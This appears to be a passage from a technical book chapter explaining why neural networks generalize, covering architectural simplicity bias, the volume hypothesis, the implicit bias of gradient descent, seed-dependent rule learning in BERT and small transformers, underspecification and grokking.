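### Convolutional and fully connected networks

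The four networks that Zhang and colleagues tested have similar numbers of parameters and can all fit random labels, but the two convolutional ones did much better on new photographs than the two fully connected ones. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, while a fully connected one has separate weights for every pixel. With some weights set to zero and others set equal, a wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any convolutional network, so the range of functions each can represent cannot explain the difference.

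Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that a fully connected network can need far more examples than a convolutional one. Their proof uses a symmetry of training. An image with d pixels can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. Suppose we rotate all the training and test images in the same way. The first layer of a fully connected network uses an image x only through weighted sums w·x. If its starting weights come from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, and ordinary gradient descent then adjusts them, the learned weights rotate along with the images. The sums keep the same values, so the network's predictions are as accurate as before.

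This is a problem even on a very easy task. Each image has d pixels, all zero except one, which is either +1 or −1, and the label is that pixel's sign. If the network is trained on fewer than d/2 examples, then at least half of the time a new image has its nonzero pixel in a position that was zero in all the training images. Because of the symmetry, the prediction can depend only on the products of the new image with the training images. These are all zero whether the pixel is +1 or −1, so the network can only guess, and its overall error is at least a quarter. A network that applies one shared weight to every pixel and adds up the results can learn the task from a single example.

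In the main theorem, the input consists of 2d random numbers, and the label indicates whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. A simple convolutional network needs a constant number of examples to reach a given accuracy, whatever d is, while a fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples, no matter how wide or deep it is.

The d² comes from counting tasks, not weight states. Because of the symmetry, a fully connected network that learns this task must be equally good at learning every rotated version of it. Rotations in d dimensions have d(d − 1)/2 free angles, about 500,000 for d = 1,000, and the labels must determine each one to some fixed precision. Each label provides at most one bit of information, so the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to the number of angles. The convolutional network's architecture already excludes nearly all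 the rotated versions.

Li and colleagues confirmed the difference on photographs, labeling each one by whether its first color channel had a larger sum of squares than its second. Convolutional networks with about 1,300 weights consistently beat fully connected ones with up to 130 million.

The popular optimizer Adam breaks the rotation symmetry because it scales each weight's step separately. It still preserves a weaker symmetry, since reordering the pixels in the same way in every image makes no difference to a fully connected network. Li and colleagues therefore added a texture task, in which the network must distinguish two adjacent bright pixels from two with a gap between them. Any learner with the weaker symmetry needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its average error to a quarter. A convolutional learner needs about seven examples to solve the task completely with 95 percent probability,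 even if the image has a million pixels.

### Parity from slightly more than n examples

Parity shows that the number of examples needed to learn a function is different from the difficulty of searching for it. Suppose the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of three input bits. If the input 100 gives 0, the first bit is not in the subset. If 110 gives 1, the second bit is in it. If 011 also gives 1, the third bit is not in it. These three examples determine the answers for all eight inputs.

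Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so each random example rules out any given wrong subset with probability one half. After n + 10 random examples, the chance that any of the 2^n − 1 wrong subsets still fits is less than 1 in 1,000. For 100 bits, 110 examples out of about 10^30 possible inputs are almost always enough to identify the correct subset. No method can reliably identify it with many fewer than 100 examples, because each label provides at most one bit of information and there are 2^100 subsets to distinguish.

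A learner that considers only the 128 parity functions of seven bits needs about 17 random examples, whereas one that gives equal weight to all 2^128 functions never has enough to predict the outputs it hasn't seen. The difference comes entirely from restricting the candidates.

Gradient descent needs far more examples than this on long strings, because the number it needs grows exponentially with n. A claim about how many examples a function requires is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the learner.

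Upper bounds call for the same caution, because they give a number of examples that suffices for a proof, and a learner may need far fewer. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derived a PAC-Bayes bound for transformers that learn combinations of parities. They assume that training finds a solution at least as flat, and with weights at least as small, as one they built by hand. For ten parities of two bits each on 20-bit strings, the version of the bound that uses some measured terms becomes non-vacuous at 8,192 examples. The purely mathematical version needs about 2 billion, although only about a million 20-bit strings exist. For the parity of a whole string, the bound grows exponentially with length, or linearly if the transformer writes out intermediate steps.

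### How much text children and language models use

For language, nobody can calculate the number of examples needed from a list of candidate functions, so developers measure how the loss falls as they add text. Finzi and colleagues use a standard formula in which the part of the loss due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/D^0.37, where D is the number of training tokens. Halving that part takes about 6.5 times as much text.

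In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), it performed better than the older Gopher, which was trained with the same amount of computation but had 280 billion parameters and only about 300 billion training tokens. Developers have since gone well beyond Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The model with 8 billion parameters mentioned earlier was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. Training a small model for longer makes sense when many people will use it, because a small model costs less per use.

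Children hear far less language. Common estimates range from about 2 million to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. For this reason, the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, set its upper limit at 100 million words. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, Chinchilla's training text was about 10,000 times that limit, and 15 trillion tokens is over 100,000 times the limit.

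These ratios compare what the two learners receive, not the minimum either needs. Children also see, touch and move things, and people respond to what they say. Language models learn many languages, programming and many facts that no child knows, and much of their text goes toward those. Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter also came from minimizing computation when text was plentiful. A developer with little text and ample computing power would choose a different ratio and could train on the same text several times.

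## Inductive bias from the architecture: which functions most weight settings compute

The parameter-function map sends far more of a network's weight states to some functions than to others. A learner that gives every weight state equal probability can therefore do much better than one that gives equal probability to all 2^128 functions from seven bits to one bit, which can only guess on inputs it hasn't seen.

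### An uneven draw of functions

We can calculate by hand how often the two-input unit from the XOR example computes a given function. The unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0. Suppose we draw w₁, w₂ and b uniformly between −1 and 1. To compute AND, the unit needs a negative constant b = −c and two weights that are each below c but sum to at least c. Those pairs of weights form a triangle of area c²/2 inside a square of area 4, and averaging over b gives a chance of 1 in 48. The same kind of calculation gives 13 in 48 each for "always 0" and "always 1". There are 16 functions from two bits to one bit, and these two take up more than half of the weight settings, while no setting computes XOR or its opposite.

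Valle Pérez and colleagues did the experiment with the small seven-input network from earlier. They drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and recorded which function each one computed. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than one in a billion billion. In fact, the same functions kept coming up. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

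1 / (88.7 × r)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The most common function thus appeared in about 1 percent of draws, and the thousandth in about 1 of 89,000. If the formula holds for all the functions, the most common is about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the rarest. That is an extrapolation, since 10 billion draws can show only the first ten orders of magnitude or so. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on the curve.

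The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity by writing each function as a string of 128 answers and counting the distinct patterns that Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, finds in the string. Every function with a high probability had a low count. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, gave similar results.

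There is a theoretical reason why common functions must be simple. An efficient code gives a function with probability P(f) a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can reconstruct the code, at least in principle, by working out all the probabilities. So a function that appears once in a thousand draws has a description of about 10 bits, plus a constant for describing the architecture and the distribution. Turned around, this limits the probability of any function whose shortest description is long. The shortest description is impossible to compute in general, so the practical version of the bound uses a stand-in K(f), such as the Lempel–Ziv measure:

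P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

The numbers a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

This is only an upper limit, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that any bias exists. For example, a machine that outputs its 128 one-bit parameters as its 128 answers is very simple, yet it computes every function with the same probability. The evidence that real networks favor some functions comes from experiments.

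Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network is large enough to compute all the functions, adding parameters should hardly change the probability of each one. The number of weight states would grow enormously, but each function's share of them would stay about the same.

Training may not find functions in proportion to these shares, so Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the small network many times on one target function. They compared how often training found each function with an approximation of that function's share of the weight states that fit the training data. The two were close, with some scatter. They used two variants of gradient descent because the plain version did not reach zero training error on the task.

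### Weakening the bias

Networks are biased toward simple functions and generalize well, but the bias may not be why they generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether it is by varying the strength of the bias. They replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. Drawing the weights from a wider bell curve makes complex functions more common in a deep tanh network but makes almost no difference in a ReLU network.

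In one experiment, tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units were trained on 64 of the 128 answers of a seven-bit function and tested on the other 64, with 1,000 random starting points per target. When the target was simple, networks whose starting weights were drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 8 made far more errors than those with standard deviation 1. The functions they learned were typically more complex than the target, whereas those learned with standard deviation 1 were typically simpler than it. A learner that picked uniformly among all the functions that fit the training answers did no better than chance. Every learner did badly on very complex targets.

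The wide networks are still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average function has a probability of 3 × 10^−39, so any particular one of the simplest functions turns up only about once in 30 trillion draws.

The preference for simple functions is too weak because there are many more complex functions. About 2^K functions have description length K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is roughly what Mingard and colleagues measured for the narrow bell curve. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of each level grows like 2^(0.2K). Functions of length 120 as a group are then about a million times as likely as functions of length 20, although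 any single function of length 120 is far less likely than one of length 20.

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues restricted the learners to functions up to some maximum complexity. As they raised the maximum above the target's complexity, the unbiased learner's error rose steadily, while the error of the network with the strong preference hardly changed. Making more functions available therefore harms a learner only if it is likely to pick them.

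The same pattern appeared with images. When Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 color photographs, wider distributions of starting weights and more layers both made complex functions and test errors more common.

Widening the distribution also changes where gradient descent starts, so these comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of volume. Mingard and colleagues therefore used random draws and the errors of functions near the target to predict how complex the learned functions should be. The predictions matched the trained seven-bit networks well. Mingard and colleagues present this as an answer to why large networks generalize at all, and leave open how much training adds to generalization.

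### Which components matter

The tanh experiments show that not all neural networks have a preference for simplicity. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that produce it. They took networks with two inputs and random weights, plotted each network's output over a grid of input values as a grayscale image, and measured how quickly the image varied from place to place and how well it compressed.

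ReLU networks produced smooth, simple images at every depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, the images became much more complex as the weights or the number of layers grew. Layer normalization removed the effect of large weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying units' outputs together, as attention does, raised complexity, while changing the network's width had no effect on it.

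Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its single layer adds up sine waves, and random weights give fast and slow waves equal strength, so its outputs look like static. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but they found it practically useless for learning.

Transformers combine components that favor simpler functions with components that favor more complex ones. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an older language model, random starting weights and one random token, then had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most likely next token. Over 1,000 draws, the untrained model's sequences were fairly simple on average. Replacing its standard units with sine or tanh units made the sequences more complex, while replacing them with ReLU units made the sequences simpler.

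These findings suggest that researchers settled on ReLU, residual connections and normalization partly because these components suit real data. The usual explanation, that they make training numerically stable, may be only part of the reason. However, the experiments mostly used small models and measured only a few kinds of simplicity. When Teney and colleagues trained networks whose complexity they had tuned to the task, some architectures still did badly.

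### Guess and check

A stronger claim, the volume hypothesis, is that most of the weight states that fit the training data, measured by volume, generalize well. If so, almost any method of finding a fit would work, and the optimizer would matter little.

One way to test the architecture's bias is to train without an optimizer. "Guess and check" draws random weights, tests whether the network labels every training example correctly, and repeats until one does. This samples fairly from all the weight settings that fit the training examples, but it can take too many tries to be practical. A random function labels 16 examples of a yes-or-no task correctly once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion.

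Chiang and co-authors, who named the hypothesis, reported that guess and check generalizes about as well as gradient descent when the networks being compared have similar training loss. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and traced the result to the starting weights. Chiang and co-authors had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which made the weights much larger than usual. Such large weights produce very large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network's answers are right. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stops while the boundary between the two classes is still close to some of the examples.

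Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, gradient descent labeled 83.6 percent of new images correctly, and guess and check labeled 82.8 percent correctly. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 percent. Guess and check did not improve, because scaling all the weights in a layer of these networks changes the size of the outputs but not the answers.

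Peleg and Hein used guess and check to find networks that fitted every example, then ran gradient descent from those networks, which improved nearly all of them. So the best solutions occupy only a small part of the space of weights that fit the examples. The architecture still accounts for much of the accuracy, since a random network that fitted the examples scored 82.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

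Widening the networks improved the results of gradient descent but left those of guess and check about the same. Adding layers made the results of guess and check worse, and those of gradient descent either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to training and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for training sets of up to 32 images.

### Why a random fit can generalize

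A short calculation shows when guess and check must work. Suppose the weight states that compute the true function take up a fraction V of the weight space. These good states always fit the examples. A bad state, with an error rate above ε, fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). On average, the bad states that still fit therefore take up less than e^(−εn) of the space. Once e^(−εn) is much smaller than V, nearly all the fitting states have an error rate of at most ε. For V = 2^−1000 and ε = 0.1, this takes a little over 7,000 examples. As in the prior-weighted bounds, the number of examples needed depends on V only through its logarithm, so V can be extremely small.

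*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved that V is large enough when a small network can compute the true function. A network with 10 units per layer fits inside one with 1,000 units per layer. The large network computes nearly the same function if the weights into those 10 units and the weights into the output stay close to the right values. This restricts 10,000 of the million weights in a typical layer and leaves the other 99 percent free.

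They considered a ReLU network with W units in each of D layers, with its weights drawn at random from all the settings that fit the training data. If a network with w units in each of d layers explains the data, the error rate is at most about w·d·W·D/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product w·d·W·D is 300,000, while the larger network has roughly 10 million parameters. An earlier proof by Buzaglo and co-authors covered only weights with a finite set of possible values.

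Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels. If a fraction ε of the training labels is wrong and the network fits them anyway, the bound on its error is on the order of W·ε. The bound is informative only for narrow networks or very clean data. With 1,000 units per layer, one wrong label in a thousand makes it vacuous.

The first bound also gets worse as W grows, so for a fixed number of examples it becomes vacuous in a wide enough network. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that guess and check does fail in wide enough networks in a simplified model. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from too few measurements, given that the table has low rank. For example, each entry in a table of rank one is a number for its row times a number for its column. The learner represents the table as a product of matrices,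 which play the role of a network's layers.

As the matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data, while gradient descent is known to do well. With two matrices, each entry of the table is a sum of many random products. As the number of terms grows, the entries become independent of each other, so measuring some of them gives no information about the rest. Adding more matrices improves guess and check until it is perfect, because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, which brings it close to rank one.

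So depth helps guess and check in this model, but it hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The theorem on width covers linear, tanh and sine units but not ReLU. Whether a random fit generalizes evidently depends on the architecture and the task, and it can't be predicted in general from the number of weight states.

### Counting the states of binary networks

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, went beyond 32 examples by directly estimating how many weight states reach each level of accuracy. They used networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. Their base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 weight states, a number with 22,866 digits.

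Guess and check would never find one that labels hundreds of images correctly. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight states that get A training images and Q test images right. The algorithm begins by treating all these numbers as equal and then takes a random walk through the weight states:

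1. Flip a few weights, here between three and nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Move to the new state with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.

The third step makes the walk less likely to return to accuracies it has already visited often. Common combinations acquire large estimates, which pushes the walk toward rare ones, such as perfect training accuracy. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. The algorithm then replaces f with its square root, which makes the corrections finer, and repeats the process until f is very close to 1.

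To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only states with at most five training errors and test accuracy in a band about 10 percentage points wide around the peak. They ran several walks in overlapping regions, and the walks occasionally swapped states. The longest computation took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walk.

The table shows test accuracy in percent on two sets of ten-category images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The first number in each pair is the most common accuracy among weight states that fit the training examples. The second is the average accuracy after gradient descent on all the training examples at once.

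| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

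The number of fitting states falls so steeply on either side of the peak that a randomly chosen one would almost certainly score close to the first number. For the base network on MNIST, the gap to gradient descent narrows from 30.2 points to 16.6 and then 13.5. It also narrows in most other cases, but for the deeper network on MNIST it falls from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rises to 12.6.

Pakman and colleagues see this as a way to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and co-authors. Yang and co-authors used much more data, and in many of their tests, typical networks that fit the training data generalized at least as well as trained ones. On this view, generalization depends mostly on the optimizer when there is little data and mostly on the architecture when there is more.

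The figures partly support this. With 30 MNIST images, a typical fitting state of the base network achieves 38 percent of gradient descent's improvement over chance (10 percent accuracy), and with 600 images it achieves 83 percent. A randomly chosen fitting state of this network can therefore capture a good deal about handwritten digits.

But a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100 percent. On MNIST, gradient descent's advantage grew when measured by the ratio of errors. A typical fitting state of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained network with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent also did better in all 18 comparisons in the table, so it consistently found states that are very rare among those that fit. The claim that the optimizer matters little is therefore wrong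 at these sizes.

The networks were tiny by current standards. The base network's weights fit into 9.5 kilobytes, and the largest training set was 1 percent of MNIST. Gradient descent also works differently with binary weights, because it has to adjust underlying continuous values and round them. The usual training on small batches gave the base network lower and more variable accuracy on MNIST, with 81.7 percent for 600 images.

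### One in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

Nobody can count the weight states of a language model this way, but researchers can estimate the volume around a single trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly drawn starting weights for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, would land near the trained weights and give almost the same predictions (within 0.01 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence). The chance was about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a number written as 1 followed by 360 million zeros.

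Scherlis and Belrose measure how far the trained weights can move in random directions before the network's predictions change too much, and use these distances to estimate the volume of the region where predictions stay similar. In n dimensions, volume grows with the n-th power of distance, so the few directions in which the weights can move farthest account for nearly all of the volume, and random sampling tends to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by sampling such directions more often, but their method still tends to underestimate the volume. The estimate also leaves out distant weight settings that compute the same function.

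These odds would count against training only if training picked weights at random. A lock with 100 dials of ten digits each has 10^100 settings, so nobody could open it by trying settings at random. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, 1,000 turns are enough. The gradient provides similar feedback for every parameter at once. The parity of a long string is hard to learn because the gradient provides almost no such feedback for it.

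Large odds against a particular outcome are also normal when there are many parameters. These odds come to about 1 in 400 billion per parameter when spread evenly over 31 million parameters. They are measured against the starting distribution, so every weight that training has pushed far outside the usual starting range also increases the odds against the outcome.

Relative volumes are more informative. Suppose one set of weight states that fit the training data has a volume of 10^−1,000,000 and another has a volume of 10^−1,000,100. A random draw from all weight states would almost never land in either set, but a draw from only the states that fit is 10^100 times as likely to land in the first as in the second. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that had overfitted and generalized badly had smaller neighborhoods than those that generalized well. A language model's neighborhood also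 shrank during training, as expected if the model was learning more complex behavior.

Training may not follow these relative volumes. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample evenly from all the weights that fit the data. They find a weaker claim more plausible, that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, though gradient descent may favor some points within it.

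### When the simple function is wrong

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up a list of whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4 was small. The smaller the divisor, the more often the answer switches as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the task with divisor 10. With 7 and 4, it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other units learned all three versions once Teney and colleagues tuned them to prefer more complex functions.

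In real data, a simple rule can also be wrong. In another test by Teney and colleagues, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a colored band, and in training both the digit and the color predicted the right answer. Networks with the strongest bias toward simplicity relied on the color. Networks read the digit best at an intermediate level of complexity and did worse beyond it. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have resisted decades of work, and using a deliberately limited network to detect shortcuts.

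Explaining generalization by volume has the same weakness. Whether a weight setting generalizes well depends on the true rule, which the training data may not determine. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between "majority" and "copy the first bit", most of the volume of weight settings that fit the data belongs to networks that copy the first bit. The volume hypothesis then holds if copying is the true rule but fails if majority is, even though the network, data and volumes are the same in both cases. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the preference for simple functions as more basic, and good generalization as a consequence of it when the target is simple.

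## Inductive bias from training: why equal networks learn different rules

Two networks with the same architecture, the same training data and no training errors can still learn different rules. This can happen with as few as two weights.

### Two weights and one example

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct output 5, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. If the loss is the squared error, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so each step changes w₂ twice as much as w₁. Starting from weights (0, 0), gradient descent moves in a straight line to (1, 2). Starting from (5, 0), it does not move at all, because the error is already zero. Both solutions fit the example, but on the input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 5.

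Of all the weights that fit, (1, 2) has the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) notes that gradient descent from zero finds the smallest-norm solution for any linear model with squared error and more weights than examples. This happens even though the loss has no term that favors small weights. Every step is a combination of the training inputs, so any part of the starting weights perpendicular to all of those inputs never changes. For the start at (5, 0), that part is (4, −2), which is the whole difference between the two solutions.

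The optimizer also affects which rule the network learns. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which here cancels the factor of two. Starting from (0, 0), both weights grow equally and end near (1.67, 1.67), so the model's output on (1, 0) is about 1.67.

### Maximum margin

Soudry and colleagues proved a matching result for linear classifiers, which output the sign of a weighted sum, trained on data that such a classifier can separate perfectly. The usual loss for an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the weighted sum multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights forever. The direction of the weights, which alone determines the classifier's outputs, converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training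 examples. Unlike with squared error, the starting weights do not affect this final direction.

The examples nearest the decision boundary determine the outcome because an example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly like e^(−m), where m is its margin. An example with m = 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with m = 10. Doubling the weights raises these margins to 10 and 20, and the ratio to about 22,000.

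A rule with a large margin can still be wrong. Suppose we train a linear classifier with no constant term on the 84 seven-bit inputs where "majority" and "copy the first bit" agree, writing the bits as +1 and −1. The boundary for copying the first bit is 1 away from the nearest examples, while the boundary for majority is only 1/√7, or about 0.38, away. No boundary has a larger margin than 1, so with enough training, gradient descent always ends up copying the first bit, even if majority is the true rule.

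Convergence is so slow that halving the remaining distance to the final direction requires roughly squaring the number of training steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A network can therefore keep changing its answers on new inputs long after its training loss is close to zero. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its error on held-out images fell from 10.4 percent after 100 passes through the data to 8.9 percent after 4,000, although its loss on those images more than doubled.

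Much less is certain for deep networks. The theorem carries over exactly if training changes only one layer and the ReLU units eventually stop switching on and off for the training examples. *Position* (2026) describes Lyu and Li's extension to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also saw margins grow during training on standard image sets. But many different solutions can have the same maximum margin in a nonlinear network, and there is no known general way to translate a preference for small weights into a preference among functions. Gerbelot and colleagues showed that even in simple linear networks, the bias depends on the loss, the scale of the starting weights and the number of layers. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, whose variants train most language models, had not reached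 the maximum-margin solution after two million passes through a small dataset.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much the learned rule can vary between copies of a real language model. They took the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, which Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs all started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small output layer, about 2,300 numbers.

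One shortcut on this task is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This usually gives the right answer on the standard data, but it fails on a pair like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", because the first sentence does not imply the second. McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on many such pairs, where the right answer is "no" and random guessing would score 50 percent.

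| Test | Worst copy | Best copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Misleading relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Misleading "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive turned into active | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On the standard test, two copies agreed 93 percent of the time on average. All the copies failed on passives, so chance made a difference only for some constructions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and co-authors found that copies relying on the shortcut and copies using grammar lay in separate low-loss regions of the weight space.

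### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The usual held-out test cannot distinguish these models, even if they behave differently on other data.

With underspecification, several rules fit the training data equally well, and different runs can learn different ones. In other cases, the data favor a shortcut. Winkler and co-authors found that a skin-cancer model relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the labels, so one would expect every run to learn to use them.

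D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences in models built for practical use. They trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The copies' accuracy varied significantly more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between copies. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

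A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, scored 86.2 percent on ordinary photographs. The accuracy of its copies still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast photographs, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones. More parameters and data improved accuracy but did not remove the variation between copies.

### Which grammar rule a language model learns

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied a case with exactly two competing rules. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. One rule moves the first such verb, while the correct English rule moves the main clause's verb. The two rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but the first-verb rule incorrectly turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

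In training, the networks saw only questions on which both rules agree, along with statements they had to copy. Which rule they learned depended on the copied statements. When none of these had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule, but when all of them had one, most runs learned it. The architecture was the same in every run, and every run scored 100 percent on new questions on which both rules agree.

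When the training data mixed both kinds of statement, the result depended on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 networks on each mixture. When 10 percent of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, some networks applied the first-verb rule every time, while others applied the correct rule 80 to 100 percent of the time. At 90 percent, most six-layer networks always used the correct rule, but some never did. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 percent because they followed neither rule consistently. The additional layers therefore made networks more consistent but did not determine which rule they followed.

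Training time also affects which rule a network learns. Qin and colleagues found that some runs swung back and forth between the two rules while their accuracy on ambiguous questions stayed perfect. Stopping such a run a few thousand steps earlier or later can produce a network with a different rule.

These networks were small and learned artificial English. In larger language models, variation between seeds often shrinks with size. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. With 160 or 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to continue a repeated sequence, though at different times. At smaller sizes, some runs never did. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found that training was highly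 consistent across seeds, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token predictions across seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models became more alike again, while those of the smallest never did.

So size probably makes language models more alike on ordinary text. But models can agree on average over ordinary text and still disagree about rare constructions, as the copies of BERT did. Fehlauer and colleagues also found weaker agreement on rare words than on common ones.

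### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, sometimes after thousands more steps, starts to answer new ones correctly. Power and co-authors described it in 2022 in small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo a prime number, where results wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 2 modulo 7, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

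One common explanation involves weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (5, 0) and weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1 percent per step. Gradient descent keeps the answer on the training example very close to 5, but it doesn't restore the perpendicular part of the weights, (4, −2), which slowly shrinks toward zero. As a result, the answer on the input (1, 0) drifts from 5 to about 2.5 after 1,000 steps and about 1.0 after 5,000.

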